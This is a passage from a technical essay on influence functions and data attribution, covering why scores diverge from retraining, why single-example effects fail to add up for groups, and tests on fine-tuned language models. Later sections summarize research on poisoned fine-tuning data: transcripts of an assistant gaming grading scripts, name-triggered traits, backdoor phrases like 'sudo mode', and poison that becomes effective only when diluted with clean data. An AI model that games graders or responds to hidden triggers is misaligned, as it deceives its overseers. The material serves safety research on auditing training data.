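| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

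For the transformer, a small language model trained on news text, linearization and solver error together make up 5% of the sum of the five parts. This small share is weaker evidence for the tangent model's accuracy than it looks, because removing one example hardly changes the network when both penalties are in place. The tangent model therefore can't be far off in absolute terms, even if its error is large compared with the effect of the removal. Bae, Ng and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects for image classifiers and small regression networks, but not for the transformer, which had by far the largest linearization error.

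The design of the experiment also affects the non-convergence gap. Every retraining run, including the one from scratch, lasted 1.5 times as long as the original training. A developer who retrains for the original number of steps avoids much of the change caused by the extra training. In the one-parameter example, retraining for the same number of steps gave +0.6, close to the influence function's +0.5.

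Bae, Ng and colleagues varied the settings of an MNIST classifier and found that wider networks had smaller linearization errors, as lazy-regime theory predicts. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced every part of the difference between influence scores and retraining. Contrary to Basu, Pope and Feizi, they found no strong relation with depth. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it makes a score a more accurate estimate of something further from the effect of retraining. Koh and Liang had reported that one solver was more accurate than another, and Bae, Ng and colleagues traced this to the two programs using different damping.

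### The objective that scores track

The first three changes lead to the modified problem that Grosse and colleagues use to justify damping. The new parameters minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, z for the example to remove and λ for the damping. Setting ε to 1/n corresponds to removing z. The last term keeps the parameters close to their trained values, and the middle term raises the loss on z. The first term keeps the outputs on all the training data close to what they were. It uses the Bregman divergence $D_i$, which for squared loss is half the squared change in the output, and for cross-entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. Minimizing it amounts to training the model on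 its own earlier predictions. Bae, Ng and colleagues call the solution, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

In the one-parameter example without damping, the PBRF gives 6.56 and the influence function gives 6.5. The two agree to first order for any network because the divergence has zero slope at the trained outputs, which makes its Hessian there exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix is also useful in practice because it favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model, according to *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses the scores to weight data for steering a model's activations.

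The table shows the rank correlations between influence function estimates and the effects of removing single MNIST images on the test loss, under three definitions of the effect.

| Model | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
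| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, chance alone gives a correlation beyond ±0.45 about one time in twenty, so most values in the first two columns are indistinguishable from zero. The high values in the last column are much harder to explain by chance.

Subtracting the effect of extra training recovers part of the agreement with influence functions without using the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For each of four small networks, Bae, Ng and colleagues continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example being scored, and took the difference. Its Pearson correlation with influence functions was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they only continued without the example. Anyone who tests a score by continuing from a trained model should therefore also continue on the full data and use that run as the baseline.

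### How long a prediction holds

The length of the new run also limits what a score can predict. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions behind influence functions and showed how to avoid four of them. For example, the loss need not be convex. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, the reweighted loss has another such point nearby, and the influence function gives its location to first order. However, retraining is not guaranteed to end there.

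The assumption they could not repair is that two runs on slightly different losses stay close. If the losses differ by a small weight ε on some examples, the distance between the parameters is at most

$$C\,\epsilon\,S\,(1+e^{2AS})$$

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradients, and A limits how fast the gradients change with the parameters. In experiments with BERT on film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the distance would double every 270 to 1,200 steps.

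Schioppa and colleagues then computed scores at one checkpoint and continued training from it with one example given slightly less weight, keeping the batches the same. They did this for 32 training examples and compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on 16 test examples at every step. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and fell steadily. They conclude that a score can predict changes in loss only over a short period of fine-tuning, and that testing it against retraining from scratch is a mistake.

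That conclusion seems too strong. For any fixed number of steps, their bound is proportional to ε, so a derivative can still be accurate for a small enough change. They also computed the scores from the starting checkpoint alone, whereas MAGIC follows the later training and predicted the results of whole runs once Ilyas and Engstrom had made training smooth. The experiment does show that a score from a single checkpoint goes out of date, and that the range in which any derivative is useful can shrink as training continues.

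Schioppa and colleagues also propose a use that fits the shorter horizon: correcting a wrong prediction. They relabelled the 50 training examples that contributed most to the prediction and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. This worked much better than relabelling random examples of the same class with BERT, but it raised the success rate by only 2% on average with the ResNet.

### Whether such a score is useful for safety

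The PBRF describes a model that learned from an example and was then adjusted to increase its loss on it, whereas a developer investigating harmful compliance wants to know about a model that never saw the example. These two models can differ greatly, because a model may keep what it learned from an example even after its loss on that example rises. One could therefore object that a score that doesn't match retraining is useless for safety, however accurately it matches the PBRF.

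Bae, Ng and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions don't need the exact result of retraining. To support this, they gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST and ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained more than 80% of the relabeled examples, and the ranking from influence functions closely matched the PBRF's.

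The MNIST test supports the reply only for tasks whose answer doesn't depend on retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples. A score can find a wrong label without predicting what retraining would do. But "Removing these pairs will bring harmful compliance below 5%" is a claim about retraining, and agreement with the PBRF is no evidence for it. A more modest defence is that developers can use scores to choose which data to remove, then retrain to check the effect. A bad score would then waste a training run instead of creating false confidence.

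Influence scores can help choose which candidates to test by retraining only if they bear some relation to the results of real retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes the correlation of EK-FAC scores with ground truth as modest across a range of datasets and architectures, and the scores tend to do worse on convolutional networks. A modest correlation can be enough to choose candidates better than at random, but the candidates still need to be tested by retraining.

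### Training randomness

Some of the prediction error would remain even with a perfect method. Suppose a method forecasts the value $\hat f$ for the query after a removal, and the developer then retrains once with a new random seed. If μ is the average result over seeds and σ² is the variance between them, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=(\hat f-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

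A better method can reduce the first term to zero. The second term is training randomness, and no forecast made without knowing the seed can reduce it. Averaging over several retrained models reduces the noise in the test, but a developer who releases a single model still faces all of the training randomness.

This noise badly affects tests of single removals. Suppose the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.001, and the query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise variance is then 400 times the variance of the effects. By the formula of Vary and colleagues, even a flawless method would reach a correlation of only 0.05 if each example had one retraining. Reaching 0.9 would take about 1,700 retrainings per example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that leave-one-out is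 "not broken, just noisy".

If researchers fix the seed, as in MAGIC's single-model setting, the result for that run is predictable in principle. But if training amplifies small differences, as Schioppa and colleagues observed, the effect of one example in that run may look as random as the effect of changing the seed. This could explain some of the low correlations that Bae, Ng and colleagues found, even though they reused the original initialization and, for most of the run, the original data order when retraining from scratch.

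### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose to predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce. The LDS tests only the change in the average. Other measures are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected the distribution made the models disagree sharply with each other but changed the average prediction only modestly. Removing a different example changed the average most. In the OLMo case, a removal could leave the average rate of harmful answers unchanged and still make one training run in ten much worse.

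To make such a prediction, a developer trains several models, computes the effect of the removal on each, and compares the results before and after. For a handwritten-digit classifier, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed that it did.

Their framework also yields influence functions without a convex loss. Let $r_t$ be the response of the parameters to slightly reducing the weight of example z, up to a constant factor. In gradient descent, it changes at each step by

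$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Once the parameters settle at a minimum, the Hessian and the gradient are fixed, and $r$ stops changing only when $Hr=\nabla L(z)$. The solution is $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, which is the influence function formula. The argument holds even if there are many minima, because it concerns only the one this run reached.

The proof covers stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. It requires training to approach the minimum fast enough, and the gradient of z to have no component in directions where the loss is flat. The response can still have a component in those directions, which the influence function leaves out. If training approaches a saddle point instead, the response grows without limit. In a concrete-strength regression task, the missing component had almost no effect on the predictions. The correlation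 between influence functions and derivatives computed through the training run reached about 0.9 late in training.

This makes the formula more plausible for long runs that converge. It is weaker evidence for language models fine-tuned for one pass through their data, because that training usually stops well before the response has settled. The retraining tests also used only small models, none larger than a digit classifier.

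### Influence from random variations of one model

Training many models is too expensive for most developers. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses random variations of a single trained model instead. The method starts at the trained parameters and takes noisy gradient steps, with a penalty that keeps it nearby. Along the way, it records the loss on each training example and each query. The influence of example i on query q is then

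$$-\operatorname{Cov}(L_i,\,f_q)$$

If the losses on the training example and the query rise and fall together, giving the example more weight should lower the loss on the query. The method never builds or inverts a curvature matrix, and the covariance between the two losses includes effects of the network's curvature that a first-order score misses. However, the variations all lie near one model, so they do not reproduce the differences between runs with new initializations.

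The paper's first retraining test used a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10. The paper's method roughly matched EK-FAC, doing slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both beat the gradient dot product and a version of TRAK that used a single checkpoint. But the retrained models trained for one pass through the data, while the model used to compute the scores had trained for eight, so the test used a different training procedure from the one behind the scores. The paper's formula also ranks the queries within each subset, whereas the usual LDS ranks the subsets for each query, so its values can't be compared with those from other papers. When the researchers repeated everything with five seeds, the methods agreed within each seed, but their accuracy varied substantially between seeds.

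Results were worse for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |

The value of 0.110 was the best from a wide search over settings, and the paper attributes the low value to the difficulty of sampling around a language model. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the gradient dot product, so its curvature matrix added little here.

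For models with 2.8 billion parameters, the paper compares only computing time and memory. With 400 training passages and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models, mostly because it doesn't have to estimate a curvature matrix first. Retraining was impractical at that scale, so the Bayesian method's accuracy on those models is unknown.

### When the model generates its own training data

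All of these questions assume that removing an example leaves the other training data unchanged. This holds for OLMo's preference training, which used a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers and the rewards they receive, so removing an early answer also changes the answers it writes later.

Suppose a faulty grader rewards one harmful answer, which raises a model's rate of harmful answers from 10% to 40%. In the next round, the model writes ten answers, and a repaired grader penalizes the harmful ones, with each penalty halving the rate. Assume the share of the ten answers that are harmful exactly equals the model's rate when it writes them.

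| Training data | Rate after round 1 | Penalties in round 2 | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 4 | 2.5% |
| First answer removed, later answers kept | 10% | 4 | 0.6% |
| First answer removed, later answers written anew | 10% | 1 | 5% |

Removing the faulty reward would make the final model twice as likely to give harmful answers, because the behaviour would be too rare in round 2 to attract many penalties. An influence function computed on the recorded data estimates the effect of removing the reward while keeping the later data fixed. Under that assumption, removal appears to make the model safer, so even a perfect estimate would have the wrong sign.

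Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the fixed-data version "replay" and the version with new data "intervention". He proves that their effects can have opposite signs even in a two-round bandit, a task in which a learner chooses between two options and is rewarded at random. To first order, the effect of changing an observation's weight is

$$\text{average replay effect}\;+\;\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

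where c runs over everything that could happen afterwards, F(c) is the final outcome in that case, and $\dot Q(c)$ is how fast the probability of c changes with the weight. With a fixed dataset, these probabilities don't change and the second term is zero.

Replaying fixed data in more detail can't supply the missing term, because it doesn't show how later data would change if the learner changed. Rege constructs learning problems that differ in this way. They agree on the original probability of every continuation and on how the learner would respond to each one, yet the same intervention has different effects in them.

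The recorded data is sufficient if the learner affects later data only through its own choices, and those choices have known probabilities. One can then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to produce it. Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed grader nearly meets these conditions. But the weights can become extreme for long texts. If a change makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely, so a few recorded answers could determine the estimate.

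Replay is more accurate when each update is small. Rege proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learner keeps a minimum probability of choosing each option. A developer can also let the later data respond to the early change for a limited number of rounds, then keep it fixed. The error is the sum of the omitted rounds' contributions, which is small if the effect of the early change fades quickly. Rege interprets methods that score only a model's most recent outputs as approximations of this kind. His worked examples are small bandits, so they don't show how large the gap is when a language model trains on thousands of its own answers.

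## Why effects of single examples do not add up to group effects

Safety decisions about training data usually concern groups of examples. A developer might drop everything from one supplier, every document on a topic or, as in Goodfire's test, the 30,000 highest-scoring preference pairs. The standard way to predict the effect of such a removal is to add up the scores of the individual examples, which was the fourth premise. This sum can be badly wrong even when the network equals its tangent model, training has converged and each example's score is exact.

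### Ten copies of one example

Suppose a model predicts a target as θ times a feature. A developer trains it with squared loss and a ridge penalty of 1 on ten identical examples, each with feature 1 and target 1, and gets θ = 10/11. If the developer removes k of the examples and retrains, θ becomes (10 − k)/(11 − k).

| Examples removed | Fitted θ | Actual change | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
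| 1 | 0.900 | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| 5 | 0.833 | −0.076 | −0.045 |
| 9 | 0.500 | −0.409 | −0.082 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.909 | −0.091 |

Removing one copy hardly changes θ because the other nine contain the same information. Removing all ten changes θ by 0.909, ten times the sum of the single effects. If the copies are removed one at a time, more than half of that change comes from removing the last one, which takes θ from 0.5 to 0.

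The model is linear in its only parameter, so it is its own tangent model. The single effects in the table are exactly what leave-one-out retraining would give, so a developer who retrained once for each example would still get the wrong forecast by adding up the results. The exact influence function does slightly worse, predicting a change of −0.083 for all ten. Adding up single effects gives an accurate group forecast only if the outcome of training is nearly linear in the data weights, and lazy training doesn't guarantee that.

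The tangent model itself still gives the right answer here if the developer refits it without the whole group. For linear regression, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact change in the query when a group S goes:

$$x_q^{\top}N^{-1}X_S^{\top}\,(I-M)^{-1}\,r_S,\qquad M=X_S\,N^{-1}X_S^{\top}$$

Here $x_q$ holds the query's features, $X_S$ has one row of features per removed example, $r_S$ lists the model's errors on those examples, and $N$ is the curvature matrix. The diagonal entries of $M$ are the leverages. The off-diagonal entries, the cross-leverages, measure how strongly the fit at one removed example depends on another. Leaving $M$ out gives the sum of the first-order scores, and keeping only its diagonal gives the sum of the exact single effects. In the ten-copies model every entry of $M$ is 1/11, so $(I-M)^{-1}$ multiplies the first-order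 sum by 1/(1 − 10/11) = 11, from 0.083 to 0.909.

When many copies are removed at once, adding a term for each pair of removed examples still leaves the sum far too small. This correction amounts to replacing $(I-M)^{-1}$ with $I+M$, which multiplies the sum by only 1.9 instead of 11. Getting within 10% of the true effect would take 25 terms of the series $I+M+M^2+\dots$.

A stronger ridge penalty makes the effects more nearly additive. With a penalty of 100, removing all ten copies changes θ by −0.091, and the effects of removing each copy alone add up to −0.083. But θ is only 0.091 before the removal, so the model has barely learned its target of 1.

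### Tests on large groups

Real datasets contain near-copies more often than exact copies, so the size of the error in practice has to be measured. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make influence functions fail. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits, and built 1,700 groups from each dataset, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups consisted of examples with similar features or similar gradients, and others of examples that all had high influence on the same test example.

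Koh and colleagues were surprised to find rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were usually too small, often by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A logistic regression is its own tangent model, so linearizing the network can't be the source of the error. Taking a Newton step with the curvature of the remaining data removed most of the error on most of the datasets. Removing a group also removes its contribution to the curvature, just as removing a single high-leverage example does. This correction needs a new matrix inversion for every group, whereas summing existing scores takes almost no computation.

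The correlation also held for groups that arise naturally. MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, records which crowdworker wrote each example. The predicted effect of dropping a crowdworker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect, depending on the genre of text.

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the ranking is so good. In theory, it can fail. When they removed copies of single examples from artificial data, the predictions were too small by a different factor for each group, which destroyed the correlation. In another artificial dataset, some predictions had the wrong sign. On the real datasets, group size may explain part of the agreement, since the groups differed in size by up to a hundredfold and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. Size would not help a developer choose between several groups that each contain 3,000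 preference pairs. The tests also used only logistic regression. For neural networks, results from Ilyas and Engstrom and from Gunn show that linear forecasts get worse as removals grow larger or more concentrated.

The LDS would not detect the failure in the ten-copies model. If the copies were part of a larger dataset of irrelevant examples, adding up scores would rank all random subsets correctly and give a perfect LDS. Hu and colleagues ask whether a method with a higher LDS is better or just fits the LDS's assumption that effects add up.

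### Why the top of the list can be the wrong group

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour with few deletions needs to find the group of a given size whose removal changes the query most. The usual shortcut is to pick the examples with the highest individual scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail in ordinary linear regression, even when each score is the exact leave-one-out effect.

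One cause is what they call amplification. If a dataset contains c copies of an example with leverage h, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the ten copies, with a leverage of 1/11 each, that is 100 times. Now add ten unrelated examples to the dataset, each with a feature of its own, and suppose that removing any one of them lowers the query by 0.02. These ten fill the top of the list, ahead of the copies at 0.009 each. Removing them lowers the query by 0.2, but removing the ten copies would have lowered it by 0.909. In the same way, a harmful behaviour that many similar preference pairs teach could leave those pairs far down a ranking, below a handful of oddities.

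The other cause is cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first. For instance, a model might have two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, a ridge penalty of 1, and two training examples, A and B. A has features (1, 0) and target 1, and B has features (1, 1) and target 4. The query is θ₁ − θ₂.

| Removed | θ₁ | θ₂ | Query | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | |
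| A | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

Both examples have positive scores, so a developer trying to raise the query's value would remove both and expect a change of 0.9. The actual change is 0.2, which is less than the change from removing B alone.

Hu and colleagues recommend an adaptive procedure that removes the top example, retrains, scores the rest again, and repeats. After B is gone, removing A would lower the query from 0.5 to 0, so the procedure stops before removing A. In their experiments with a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small network for handwritten digits, it beat the one-pass ranking at every group size. It doesn't solve amplification, because if it were allowed ten deletions, it would still pick the ten unrelated examples. At every step, removing any one of them has a larger effect than removing one more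 copy. The procedure also needs a retraining for every deletion, or 30,000 retrainings for a removal as large as Goodfire's.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* proposes a correction that takes less computation. It adds one term to the sum of scores for each pair of removed examples, based on how similarly the two examples' parameter shifts affect the query. The corrected predictions tracked retraining better than the plain sum on all six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. However, the added terms account only for the curvature of the query. If the query is linear in the parameters, as θ is in the ten-copies model, the terms are zero and the forecast is still ten times too small.

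The pair terms may be more useful for choosing data than for forecasting. The paper also selected instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, penalizing candidates that resembled those already chosen. This beat the competing methods on five of seven tasks, while ranking by ordinary influence did worse than random selection. Top-ranked examples tend to resemble each other, so some of the information in them is redundant.

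### Redundancy in image generators

As a dataset grows, each example has more near-copies that can replace it. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT measured the effect of this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, a 2026 paper in Nature Communications. According to MIT's press release, *When AI art has no author* (WebWire, 2026), they built image generators out of many small components and trained each component on a different slice of the data. To find out what a generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off the components trained on it, which required neither retraining nor influence scores. The remaining components form a working generator that was never trained on the image, so the comparison involves no linear approximation.

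For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford measured the distance from the original to the most different version that could result from removing one piece of training data. They did this for 24 generators trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The distance shrank as the dataset grew, following an inverse power law. With large datasets, they could often remove any single image, or every image by one artist, without changing the picture. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reproduces a picture from a generator trained on works by 744 artists, next to the versions it would have produced without each artist's work.

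Switching off components could itself have caused the decline, since a generator made of many parts may be unusually robust to losing a few. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 separate models at small scale and saw the same decline. The decline might also have occurred only because each removal was a smaller share of a larger dataset, but it persisted when they kept that share constant.

The ten-copies model behaves in the same way when the number of copies grows:

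| Copies in the data | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing 10% | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.000099 | 0.0011 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.00011 | 0.999 |

As the dataset grows, the effect of one copy falls as the inverse square of the dataset's size and the effect of a fixed share also falls, but the effect of the whole group rises slightly. This is only an analogy, since a collection of pictures doesn't consist of copies, but it shows that measurements like Dai and Gifford's are compatible with complete dependence on a larger group.

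Dai argues that if removing any one piece of data leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any single piece. That is correct for single pieces. The press release also suggests that the data and the picture are no longer connected, but this doesn't follow. If a famous photograph appeared a thousand times in the training data and the generator reproduced it exactly, removing any one copy would change nothing. Even if removing all of an artist's works leaves the picture unchanged, that shows only that the other artists' works were enough to produce it.

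### Whether a near-zero score is an error

For redundant data, a score near zero is the correct answer to the question of what would happen without this one example. It becomes an error when a developer adds it to other such scores, or takes it as a sign that the example is harmless. The same score can also arise for other reasons:

| Example | Effect of removing it | Effect of removing everything like it |
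|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the query | None | None |
| One of many that teach the behaviour | Almost none | Large |
| The only one that teaches it, and already fitted closely | Large | Large |

A first-order score can be close to zero in all three cases, but in the last one only because it ignores leverage. A developer can separate irrelevant from redundant examples by looking at the tangent kernel before the curvature matrix adjusts it. Each of the ten copies has a kernel value of 1 with the query, while an irrelevant example has a value of 0. If many examples have a large kernel value but a tiny score, the group may matter more than the sum of its scores, but the developer has to remove the whole group to find out. *GUDA*, a 2026 method for image generators, directly estimates the effect of such a removal by briefly training the finished model further instead of retraining it from scratch.

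Language models show signs of the same redundancy. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes a learning signal spread across the dataset when one model trains on another's answers. The student model can inherit an unwanted trait even after researchers filter out the documents that obviously display it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies traits that a model picks up from the teacher model that wrote its fine-tuning answers, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both of these traits, but dropping the prompts did not.

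Redundancy could produce this pattern. In the ten-copies model, deleting three copies leaves θ at 7/8 (0.875) because the other seven still have the old target. Keeping the three and changing their targets to 0 lowers θ to 7/11 (about 0.64). Changing the targets adds evidence against the behaviour, which deletion can't do. Engels and Nanda leave open which features of the data let the traits survive filtering. The result suggests that a developer using a deletion test can wrongly rule out a set of examples whose answers would be worth replacing.

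### Poison that works only when diluted

When training data is redundant, the remaining examples can make up for the ones removed. Sometimes two groups of examples have an effect only when they are combined. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in fine-tuning data they had deliberately poisoned.

In their safety-related experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 970 examples in every run and varied the share that were poison. The poison examples were transcripts in which an assistant games the stated grading criterion of a harmless task. Each came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks the model to care only about passing the grading script. Developers use such prompts in the hope that a model will tie the bad behaviour to the request and behave normally without it. The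 clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers for misalignment.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| 970 poisoned examples | 6.7% |
| 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples | 15.7% |

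Replacing four fifths of the poison with clean data more than doubled the misalignment under the inoculation prompt. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, training on the mixture led to 4.5% misalignment, about the same as in the original model. All runs took the same number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the difference. These figures come from three runs per setting, each measured at its worst point.

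The effect was much larger in a less harmful experiment. Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned only on them never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without that instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as on the largest mixture still produced no German answers. Removing the names from the prompts reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings they tried, so the effect depended on some feature that marked the poisoned examples.

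Their explanation is a ridge regression with two features, one for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger (the name). Let t and g be the weights that the model gives to them. Poisoned examples have both features and show the trait, so they push t + g towards 1. Clean examples have only the task feature and lack the trait, so they push t towards 0. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the regression minimizes

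$$n_p\,(t+g-1)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

The constants a and c are the ridge penalties on the two weights, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. A name is a small part of a prompt, so the model needs a larger change in its weights to respond to it, which makes c much greater than a. With poison alone, the cheapest solution is to attribute the trait to the task. In ordinary conversation the task is absent, and the trait doesn't appear. Clean examples make that solution expensive and shift the trait to the trigger. The trait's strength in a conversation that mentions Michael is

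$$g=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The formula also predicts that adding unrelated data won't increase the strength. In the number experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German answers, as predicted, but in the misalignment experiment some general datasets still had an effect, though a weaker one.

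The regression does not account for some of what Clarke and colleagues observed. With plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, the number experiment produced no German answers, and another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. They therefore treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis. They also tested only small models, on data made for the experiments.

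Like the ten-copies model, this regression is linear in its parameters, so it is possible to compare exact group effects with first-order scores that contain no linearization error in the network. Starting from the mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the trait's strength changes as follows:

| Removed | Sum of first-order scores | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| All poisoned examples | −0.17 | −0.76 |
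| All clean examples | −0.01 | −0.73 |
| Both | −0.18 | −0.76 |

Removing either group almost eliminates the trait. The two effects add up to nearly twice the effect of removing both groups, so no way of dividing the credit between them can predict all three removals. The scores of the clean examples add up to almost zero, because removing 1,000 of the 100,000 would leave the same contrast. A developer who relied on the scores would wrongly conclude that the clean data does not contribute to the trait.

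An influence score is accurate only near the data weights at which it was computed. In this regression, each poisoned example scores more than 500 times as high in the mixture as it does in the poisoned set alone. A developer could therefore vet a supplier's dataset by itself, find only negligible scores, and still introduce the poison's effects by mixing the dataset with other data. Recomputing the scores on the final mixture would reveal the poison, but those scores would also become inaccurate once the developer added or removed enough data.

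The misalignment experiment also suggests that partial filtering can increase harm. Suppose a developer finds four fifths of the 970 poisoned transcripts and replaces them with honest answers to similar tasks. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, this corresponds to the increase from 6.7% to 15.7%. A score computed before the replacement treats the other transcripts as fixed, so it does not show that fewer poisoned transcripts will do more harm. A test under the ordinary prompt would also miss the change.

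## Retraining tests on fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint should be the easiest case for a linearized score, but published results on fine-tuned language models range from below chance to fairly good. Much of this variation arises because researchers used the scores for different tasks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on small datasets and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was of the same kind as the query. One task mixed 20 answers to harmful requests with harmless instructions. Another used examples from five or ten classes of emotion, grammar exercise or arithmetic problem. The last used backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that switch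 on harmful answers.

They tested three gradient-based scores against a simple baseline, RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations on the two texts. The gradient-based scores were the gradient dot product and two methods that approximate the inverse curvature matrix, DataInf and LiSSA. The table gives the share of queries for which the top-ranked example was of the expected kind.

| Task | Llama-2: gradient-based | Llama-2: RepSim | Mistral: gradient-based | Mistral: RepSim |
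|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50% of the data | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 0.1–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |
| Emotions | 27–33% | 89% | 36–44% | 92% |
| Grammar exercises | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

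When 8% of the data is harmful, a random pick is right 8% of the time, so the gradient-based scores did worse than chance on Llama-2. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could cause this, since they would score highly on many queries. RepSim's advantage is smaller than it looks in the table. On Mistral, only 16% of RepSim's top 20 examples were harmful in that setting, compared with 10–11% for the gradient-based scores. A developer who deleted those 20 would have left most of the harmful data in place.

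### Li and colleagues' explanations

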